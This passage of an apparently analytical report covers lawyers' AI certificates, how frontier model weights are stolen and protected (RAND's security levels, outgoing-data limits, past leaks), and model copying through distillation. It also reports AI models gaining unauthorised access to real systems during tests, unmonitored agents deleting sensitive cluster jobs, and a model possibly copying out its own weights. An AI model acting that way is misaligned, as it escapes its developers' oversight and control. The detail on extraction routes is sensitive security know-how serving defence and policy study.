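Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign a filing in a US federal court already certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Judge Castel relied on this rule when he fined the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*. In May 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas also required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI would draft any part of their filings or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered a similar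 rule but decided against it in June 2024.

Such a certificate largely repeats an existing duty. Supporters can argue that it reminds lawyers of that duty at a useful moment and leaves them no excuse, but a lawyer can sign it without checking anything, just as a chatbot user can ignore a disclaimer. No one has tested certificates in a randomised trial, and lawyers have kept filing invented cases despite court orders and fines. A stricter rule could require a link to each cited case in an official database, which would be hard to provide for an invented case. Requiring copies of the cases would be weaker, since the lawyers in *Mata* filed copies that ChatGPT had written. Neither rule would catch false descriptions of real cases.

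Sign-off duties in other workplaces similarly make someone responsible for the work without giving that person the time or knowledge to check it. An employee who must approve 60 AI-drafted letters an hour has one minute for each. The Nairobi clinics avoided much of this problem by having clinicians reach their own judgment before the model checked their notes.

The theoretical computer science conference STOC requires authors to show that they understand their papers. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, which are made public under their names. Every paper must come with a video of an author explaining it. This takes more effort than a signature, although an author could read out an explanation that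 AI wrote. Even with these rules, the public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as each of the previous two conferences received.

The video also can't establish that a result is correct, because an author may understand a proof well and still miss an error in it. Proof-checking software can catch that error, but a proof can pass even if none of its authors understands it.

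## How model weights are stolen and protected

Overreliance does harm through a model's answers. A thief wants the model itself, and above all its weights.

### What a thief gains

Most of a model's cost comes before anyone uses it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are for 2023 models, but they show why someone might steal a model rather than train one.

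The thief still needs hardware to run the model. If the weights take up three terabytes, in line with Toner's estimate, they would fill the memory of 16 AI chips with 192 gigabytes each, and running the model would take somewhat more chips than that. A company or a well-funded criminal group could rent that many, whereas training GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years. The thief also has to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

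Stealing the weights also gets around filters that run outside the model, as Amodei warned the Senate in 2023. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) states that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5 widely, with additional classifiers that block dangerous requests, and offers Mythos 5 only to invited customers because it is so good at attacking computer systems. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would in effect have Mythos 5 without any classifiers, and could retrain it to refuse less.

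Anthropic's report describes a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company keeps for internal use, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A thief who took its weights would have abilities that no customer can buy.

A stolen model soon loses much of its commercial value, because leading developers replace their best models within months and the thief does not get the replacements. But a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after its developer has replaced it.

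### Algorithms, data and chip designs

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for designing and training models. Toner points out that one may fit in a single sentence of an internal message, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads when they change employers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to obtain them and notes that some secrets can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND still considers the problem manageable, partly because most leading developers may already take the basic precautions.

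Training data includes trillions of words of scraped text, and examples and ratings that people are paid to produce. Competitors can scrape much of the same text themselves, so the paid data is probably the better target for theft. Chip designs are hard to use without an advanced factory, and Taiwan's TSMC runs most of those.

Weights are easier to guard than secrets such as a model's architecture and training methods. They form one very large file, and few people need to read all of it, whereas many engineers need to know the architecture. That is partly why RAND's 2024 study concentrated on weights. But a company that protects only its weights could still lose the methods it will use to train its next model.

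### Routes to the weights

For a 2024 study, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 methods attackers could use to steal model weights. Most involve insiders, network intrusion, suppliers or physical access. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against other kinds of targets.

The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. An insider may act alone, or an outsider may bribe or threaten an employee or get an accomplice hired. Colleagues sometimes see warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

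Outside intruders get in by exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password or finding a badly configured system. They can sometimes use an old flaw. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in software whose maker had fixed it more than two years earlier. Intruders may also find a second copy of the weights that is less well guarded.

AI companies also depend on cloud providers, outside software and contractors. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to the company's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Anthropic's restricted model. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use the model but did not reach its weights.

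Physical attacks include entering a data centre, tampering with equipment and picking up the signals that machines give off. RAND's list of attacks also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. Another attack on the list is using a model's answers to copy its abilities, which requires no access to the weights file.

Strong protection against one route does not make up for weak protection against another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed administrator. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

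### Five levels of security

RAND defined five levels of security by the attackers that each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, access logs, a second login step |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tests by outside experts |
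| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few copies, no direct reading of the weights, approval by two people |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Weights on isolated machines, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

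Level 2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers among the biggest risks for a company at that level. Level 4 covers groups that can run more than a hundred such operations a year. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Levels 3, 4 and 5 call for two, four and eight independent layers of defence. A layer is independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, two layers reduce the chance to one in a hundred and four to one in ten thousand. But this calculation doesn't apply if one administrator can switch off all four layers, because an attacker then needs to compromise only that administrator.

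The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about each higher one. At the extremes, some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought so low a limit was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's level 3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a system that limits output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

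There was overwhelming agreement about confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. The technology was not yet ready for routine use on AI chips in mid-2024.

Higher security levels also slow a company's own work. Researchers who can't read the weights directly have to give up some popular debugging tools, and a security review may delay a routine change. A company that competes on speed therefore has a reason to choose a lower level than the public would, particularly since much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

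### What the laboratories say

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put more than 100 security controls in place for Claude Opus 4, mainly against "sophisticated non-state attackers". The controls included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and allowing only listed programs to run. Anthropic calls this standard AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic uses its own numbering, but this level covers attackers similar to those in RAND's level 3.

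The August 2026 risk report keeps roughly the same scope. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic aims to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. The company says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers. The report lists ten controls, but the public version blacks out caveats about six of them and doesn't identify the six. This may deny attackers useful information, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing which controls have weaknesses.

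Anthropic also gives three reasons why weights may become harder to protect:

- It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, so attackers have more places to try.
- AI models are improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing.
- As developers make it harder to misuse or copy a model through normal access, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

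The third reason suggests that developers should strengthen weight security while they restrict normal access. Otherwise, making a model harder to copy through normal access may encourage attackers to steal its weights, which is worse.

An outside critic argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic falls short even of its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules for handling more dangerous models. In the policy, Anthropic promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, which the critic takes to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That would be hard to achieve, because Anthropic rents computing from large cloud companies, whose staff can get to the machines. But the critic could not inspect Anthropic's controls, and Anthropic promises protection against "most attackers' attempts", so it could meet the policy and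 still have its weights stolen.

Independent inspection could settle more of this than outsiders' arguments. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. In April, Toner reminded senators that RAND had found many areas where AI companies could improve their security immediately.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also published security standards. The 2025 versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect a model once it reaches a given capability. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its own security requirements for models that OpenAI rates as highly capable. Both documents describe the security a class of models should have, but not which attackers a company's systems would stop today. Anthropic's statement about its competitors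 doesn't show this either, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights gives defenders an advantage, because a large file takes time to send. If a file has *S* bytes and a connection carries *r* bits per second, sending it takes

t = 8S / r

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could send the three-terabyte file in 6 hours and 40 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take about nine months. Security staff would have much longer to notice it, and the developer might have replaced the model before it finished.

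Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025 and called them preliminary. Its systems look for unusual amounts of outgoing data and can block the traffic. The company expects the limits will eventually be low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to take the weights before someone noticed. To set up the limits, Anthropic had to learn what data normally leaves its systems, which also helped it detect other problems.

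A thief can shorten the transfer by taking less data. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a model can still perform well with 4 bits per weight, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Many large models also contain separate "experts", only some of which are used for any given token, so part of the file might be useful on its own. RAND therefore suggests much stricter limits. At level 3, a system that lets researchers run their own code on the weights might release no more than 1% of the weights' size per year. At level 4, all the connections out of an isolated system might together release no more than 5%.

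| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 5% of full size per year | At 1% of full size per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, full precision | 3,000 GB | 6 hours 40 minutes | 9 months | 20 years | 100 years |
| All weights, 4 bits each | 750 GB | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 weeks | 5 years | 25 years |
| A quarter of the weights, 4 bits each | 188 GB | 25 minutes | 17 days | 15 months | 6 years |

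One megabit per second is about 26 times RAND's 5% limit for a file of this size. RAND advises planners to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of the full file, and preferably to assume it is even smaller.

Legitimate traffic makes it difficult to set a strict limit on outgoing data. A chatbot that sends a billion answers a day, each about 1,000 characters long, needs connections that can carry at least a terabyte of text a day. An attacker who took over all that capacity could send the three-terabyte file in three days, though users would notice that the answers had stopped. Hiding the theft in 1% of the traffic would take 300 days.

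Limiting how much data each server can send out only partly protects the weights. A popular service may run thousands of copies of a model, and an intruder who controlled them all could take a different piece of the weights from each. These limits are easier to apply to systems that rarely need to send out much data, such as those that store weights or run experiments.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some thought limits were extremely useful and could work without interfering with legitimate use, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate use and still not stop a thief. The experts may have had different systems in mind, since a limit that hardly affects a storage server could stop a chatbot from working.

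Even a perfect limit on network traffic would leave several ways to take or use a model:

- Someone with physical access could carry the weights out on a portable drive, which can easily hold three terabytes.
- Someone with authority to copy weights, for instance to a new data centre, could send a copy to the wrong place.
- An intruder could use the model on the company's own machines and take only its answers.
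- A customer could train another model on the answers.

The limits would also do little to protect smaller files. RAND warns that they may not work for much smaller models if those become dangerous enough to need protection. A training method that fits in one sentence would get through any limit that still allowed staff to send email.

### What thieves have taken so far

Outsiders have obtained the weights of an advanced model at least once, when Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023. Meta had been giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, so nobody needed to break into the company to get them. About a week after Meta announced the model, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each. RAND describes the leak as irreversible and counts LLaMA among the most capable models of its time.

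RAND also mentions an arguable second case. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of one of its early customers. In both cases the developer had chosen to share the weights, so better protection of its own servers would not have prevented the leak.

In 2023, an intruder stole algorithmic secrets from OpenAI's internal messages. The intruder did not reach the systems where the company built and kept its models, according to the *New York Times*, which made the breach public more than a year later, in July 2024.

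According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of Google's documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. During that period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company in China. The trade secrets in the case did not include any model's weights. Two thousand pages of plain text is about six megabytes and would take less than a minute to send at 1 megabit per second.

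Ding was convicted in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison minus one day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) and ordered more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, 2026).

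Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His case is still good evidence that an insider can remove AI secrets over many months, but it is weaker evidence of state espionage than it seemed when Toner cited it in April.

In spring 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company in the AI supply chain. That is more than the three-terabyte weights file in the example above, but a frontier developer may guard its weights much better than Mercor guarded its data. Toner thinks much of the stolen data could probably help train advanced models.

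| Incident | What outsiders obtained | Did it include weights? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | The model, after Meta shared it with researchers | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Internal discussions of how the company develops AI | No |
| Google (Ding), 2022–2023 | Documents on chips, networking and supercomputer software | No |
| Mercor, 2026 | Four terabytes, much of it probably usable for training | None known |

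As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone breaking into a developer and stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the developer may never notice. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief who sold or published a stolen model would probably reveal the theft, so an undetected theft is more likely to have been committed by someone who kept the model secret, such as an intelligence agency.

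Intruders can also be AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after a mistake in an outside company's setup had connected the models to the internet.

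A model could in principle copy its own weights out of the company. Anthropic argues that it would probably catch an attempt, but Mowshowitz is not convinced that it can reliably stop future models. Another incident in the August report supports his doubt. Unmonitored agents deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to check. Copying a file would not have left missing jobs to alert anyone.

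## Copying a model through its answers

A customer who can query a model can also save its answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. This doesn't require access to the weights file, so limits on outgoing data don't help, and each request may look like ordinary use.

### From probabilities to sampled answers

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described the original method in 2015. They wanted a small, cheap model, the student, to do nearly as well as a large one, the teacher. Toner notes that they designed it for image and speech recognition. Suppose a photograph shows a wolf. An ordinary training label contains only the word "wolf", but the teacher might answer 90% wolf, 9% dog and 1% sofa, which also tells the student that wolves look more like dogs than like sofas. The student learns by minimising

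loss = −Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v)

where the sum runs over every possible label *v*. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and his co-authors also flattened the probabilities during training, so that the small ones would count for more. At a "temperature" of 2, for example, the teacher's odds of 10 to 1 for wolf over dog become about 3 to 1. In their speech test, one network trained in the normal way classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly and ten networks together managed 61.1%. A single student of those ten reached 60.8%.

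Companies that sell access to a language model usually return words, not a full list of probabilities. Today's copiers therefore train on the words. They send a prompt *x*, record the teacher's answer as tokens y₁ to yₙ, and train the student to minimise

loss = −Σ log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Developers minimise the same sum when they first train a model, but they use scraped text instead of a teacher's answers. If the student gave the teacher's next token a 50% chance, the token adds 0.69 to the loss. If the student gave it 1%, it adds 4.6, so training changes the student most where it would have written something else. Averaged over many answers, the loss at each token equals the 2015 loss, as long as the teacher draws its tokens from its unaltered probabilities. But each answer reveals only the one token the teacher chose at each position, so the copier needs much more data.

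A teacher can also write exercises for the student or grade its attempts. Reinforcement learning on those grades may lead the student to solutions that the teacher never wrote.

### What transfers

The student learns the teacher's skills on the kinds of questions the copier asks. It also learns the teacher's style and mistakes, because training rewards it for matching the teacher's answers, whether or not they are true. Some skills spread beyond those kinds of questions. Anthropic found in its own experiments, described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that distilling a frontier model can help a student acquire dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects.

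The teacher's safeguards mostly do not transfer. Filters that run outside the model are not part of its answers, and a copier can delete any refusals before training. The copier also does not get the teacher's weights or architecture. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that distillation cannot steal a whole model and can only speed up or replace some phases of training. The copier still needs a model to train, chips to train it on and people who know how to train it.

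In 2024, however, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used an API to extract actual weights, the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, for under $20. The last layer turns perhaps 1,000 or 2,000 internal numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. The scores can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as there are internal numbers, which let the researchers work out the layer's weights by collecting enough scores. They needed information about token probabilities that the API gave out at the time, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The method did not recover the deeper layers, which hold most of a large model's weights.

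### What Anthropic counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. A busy programmer might send that many requests in a few weeks. But usage varied widely. Moonshot, one of the three companies, made over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, or at least 3,400 per account on average.

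Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

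Anthropic's September report named seven companies and gave much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May–July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May–July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
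| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

The counts cover periods that differ too much to rank the companies. According to Anthropic, SenseTime has no count because it bought saved conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company.

Users of the Chinese services were victims along with Anthropic. Anthropic also found that Moonshot had quietly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as coming from its Kimi model. It passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who thought he was using Kimi sent Anthropic internal code and working passwords this way.

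These are one company's counts of its competitors' behaviour. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by an American think tank on technology and national security, warns that nobody has independently verified such figures. Anthropic also cites the copying in its campaign for export controls on chips. But other American developers have reported similar activity. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

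If the answers average 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens. That is a tiny fraction of the trillions of words in a leading model's first training phase, but far more than the thousands of conversations OpenAI used to fine-tune the first ChatGPT. Claude Fable cost $50 per million output tokens in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and even at that price the 16 billion tokens would cost only $800,000.

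### The American advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that saying the government knew about the campaigns is a weaker charge than saying it directed them.

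The agencies list which American models each company copied, and some of the dates are inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek copied twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after both releases.

| Chinese model | First released | American models on its list that came out later |
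|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews (March and April), Claude Sonnet 4 (May), Grok 4 (July), Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |

There may be an innocent explanation, since DeepSeek and MiniMax kept updating these models and could have used answers from later American models in later versions. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released on 29 September 2025, which is not "mid-2025", so either the list or the period is wrong.

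The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. That figure is for the original V3, which DeepSeek trained in 2024, so answers from models released in 2025 can't have been used to train it, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o already existed. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the figure also covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

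Two claims about Moonshot are odd for other reasons. Its list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic doesn't confirm this in its report from the same month, where it describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models and mentions one distillation case involving Fable, apparently a failed attempt by Z.AI.

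This suggests that the agencies assembled their list carelessly, and they have not published the evidence outsiders would need to check the rest of it. It does not clear the companies, because Anthropic's evidence is separate and more detailed.

### "Critical core" or one factor among several

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development work. Five months earlier, Toner had told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the primary factor in how quickly Chinese developers follow American ones. She thought other factors, including real innovation by Chinese engineers, were at least as important.

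Toner had not seen the later counts, and 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone is far more than anyone had reported in April. The number of requests indicates how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers. Anthropic ran its own experiments and found a significant improvement from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it gave no figures, and the result can't establish how good Qwen or Kimi would have been without the copied answers.

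Benchmarks also can't show how much of China's progress comes from copying. SCSP estimates that the American lead on Epoch AI's capability index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. American developers may have sped up, so the lead's growth while copying increased doesn't rule out copying as the main cause of Chinese progress. SCSP cautions that the gap can't be used to separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of copied skills.

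If the copying stopped, these companies could pay experts to write training examples, as American developers do, though this is slower and more expensive. They could also learn from open-weight models. In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that these models are now so strong that developers need the Claude and GPT APIs less. According to the technology blog Interconnected, an end to the copying would set some laboratories back temporarily and hurt independent ones more than the big technology companies.

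Toner's judgement fits the public evidence better than the agencies' does, because distillation speeds up one part of a long process and the companies have other, more expensive ways to do that part. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that foreign developers who build on distillation may find their abilities fragile once American companies get better at stopping it (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). He could be right about a company that copies instead of learning to do the work itself.

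### What China and the companies replied

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. China gave its fullest official answer on 27 July, after American officials had threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said the accusations lacked any evidence or legal backing and amounted to a double standard. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

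The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out so soon after American ones that distillation can't explain them. This argument is weak if MiniMax could switch to a new Claude model within a day, though turning the answers into a finished product takes longer.

The charge of a double standard is partly true. The American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model it released in July, according to Fortune. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids using Claude to build competing models. A closer parallel comes from Elon Musk's court case with OpenAI. Asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly" and added that AI companies generally distil one another (Interconnects' *The distillation panic*).

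When the advisory appeared in September, an embassy spokesman dismissed it as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Ten days later, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models.

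### Is it theft?

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. According to Toner, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the copying broke their terms of service. But a company suing for breach has to identify a defendant, and the accounts are in false names. The companies behind them are also in China, where an American judgment would be hard to enforce.

Trade secret law could offer stronger remedies, but it protects only secrets, and an answer that any customer can buy is hardly secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act also expressly allows people to work out a secret by studying a product, though it counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain one. Toner thinks a copier who uses distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could perhaps be liable. A claim over a model's hidden reasoning looks stronger, because the developer withholds it and the copier obtains it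 by trickery.

Copyright gives the developers little help. American copyright law does not protect text without a human author, and OpenAI's terms give customers any rights that do exist in the answers. As of June 2026, export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation either (Osmonbekov, in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to act on.

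The copiers' means of access is easier to condemn than the distillation. Anthropic describes false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, some of them belonging to other customers. Using these would be unlawful whatever the copier wanted from the model. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, also considers the means of access a bigger problem than the training.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter in July that makes the same distinction. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. They called distillation an essential technique and asked governments to deal with unlawful extraction through narrow rules, not broad restrictions. The signatories have their own interests, since cheap open models create demand for Nvidia's chips, and Meta released a model in August trained partly by distillation.

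Developers who complain about copying also have to justify their own use of other people's text. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and critics raised the case as soon as Anthropic accused the Chinese companies (Fortune (2026)). An author could fairly ask why it is acceptable to train on a novel without permission if training on Claude's answers is theft.

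One reply is that a rival chatbot competes directly with Claude, while a chatbot rarely replaces a particular novel. Many authors would dispute that. But the legal position is more consistent than it looks. The judge in the authors' case found that training on books could be fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, so there too the developer's main legal trouble came from how it had obtained the text. A developer that asked courts to treat training on its answers as a wrong in itself would be arguing against the principle that protects its own models.

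### Watching accounts

Developers can look for patterns of use that distinguish copying from ordinary use. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful data analysis, which looks harmless on its own but is suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The three agencies also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance.

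Detectors of copying, like detectors of machine-written essays, can flag many honest users because honest users vastly outnumber the rest. Suppose a provider has 5 million accounts and copiers control 25,000 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else will flag 22,500 copiers and 24,875 honest customers. If the provider bans everyone it flags, it loses more honest customers than copiers. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 5,000 honest customers would lose their accounts. A company that tests its own software by sending thousands of similar prompts is especially likely to be wrongly flagged.

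Anthropic now tries to trace groups of accounts to an organisation before acting, and asks some suspicious customers to prove their identity. Both steps should reduce wrongful bans, although identity checks take time and require customers to give up some privacy. Bans alone have not stopped determined copiers. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, the company moved its traffic to other accounts. Monitoring also can't catch a copier who buys old conversations from a reseller, because the copier doesn't send the model any new questions.

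### Hiding the reasoning

Many models work through a problem in text before they answer. This reasoning is valuable to a copier. If a student sees only that the answer to a hard problem is 42, the loss contains a token or two. If it sees 500 tokens of working, it learns every step. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Google quickly went from showing Gemini's reasoning to hiding it, probably out of the same fear, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

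Copiers have tried to recover the reasoning. One tested over 12,000 different requests on Claude. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic responded by restricting how new API accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation, which presumably also inconveniences developers with honest reasons to make such edits.

Hiding a model's reasoning can also make it harder for other users to catch mistakes. A doctor or programmer who could read the full reasoning might notice a wrong assumption that a summary may leave out. Outside researchers lose material too. Interconnects mentions prominent early research on reasoning that built on Gemini's visible reasoning text.

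### Sharing what each company sees

Copiers spread their requests over several providers, so each sees only part of the pattern. In April the White House promised to share information about such campaigns with American companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. A presidential memorandum of 5 June required agencies to partner with the companies for this purpose.

Competitors who exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law. The companies already share some of this information under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but Toner heard in private conversations that their lawyers advise them to limit what they share. She wants the Justice Department to state clearly what they may do. That would help the companies, but if one provider wrongly flagged a customer, that customer could then lose access to all of them. Shared lists would therefore also need a way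 to appeal.

### Altering the answers

The agencies' most contentious recommendation is that providers "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers to make the copied data less useful. If this works, it has an advantage over a ban, because a copier who doesn't notice the changes won't open new accounts and may waste months of training.

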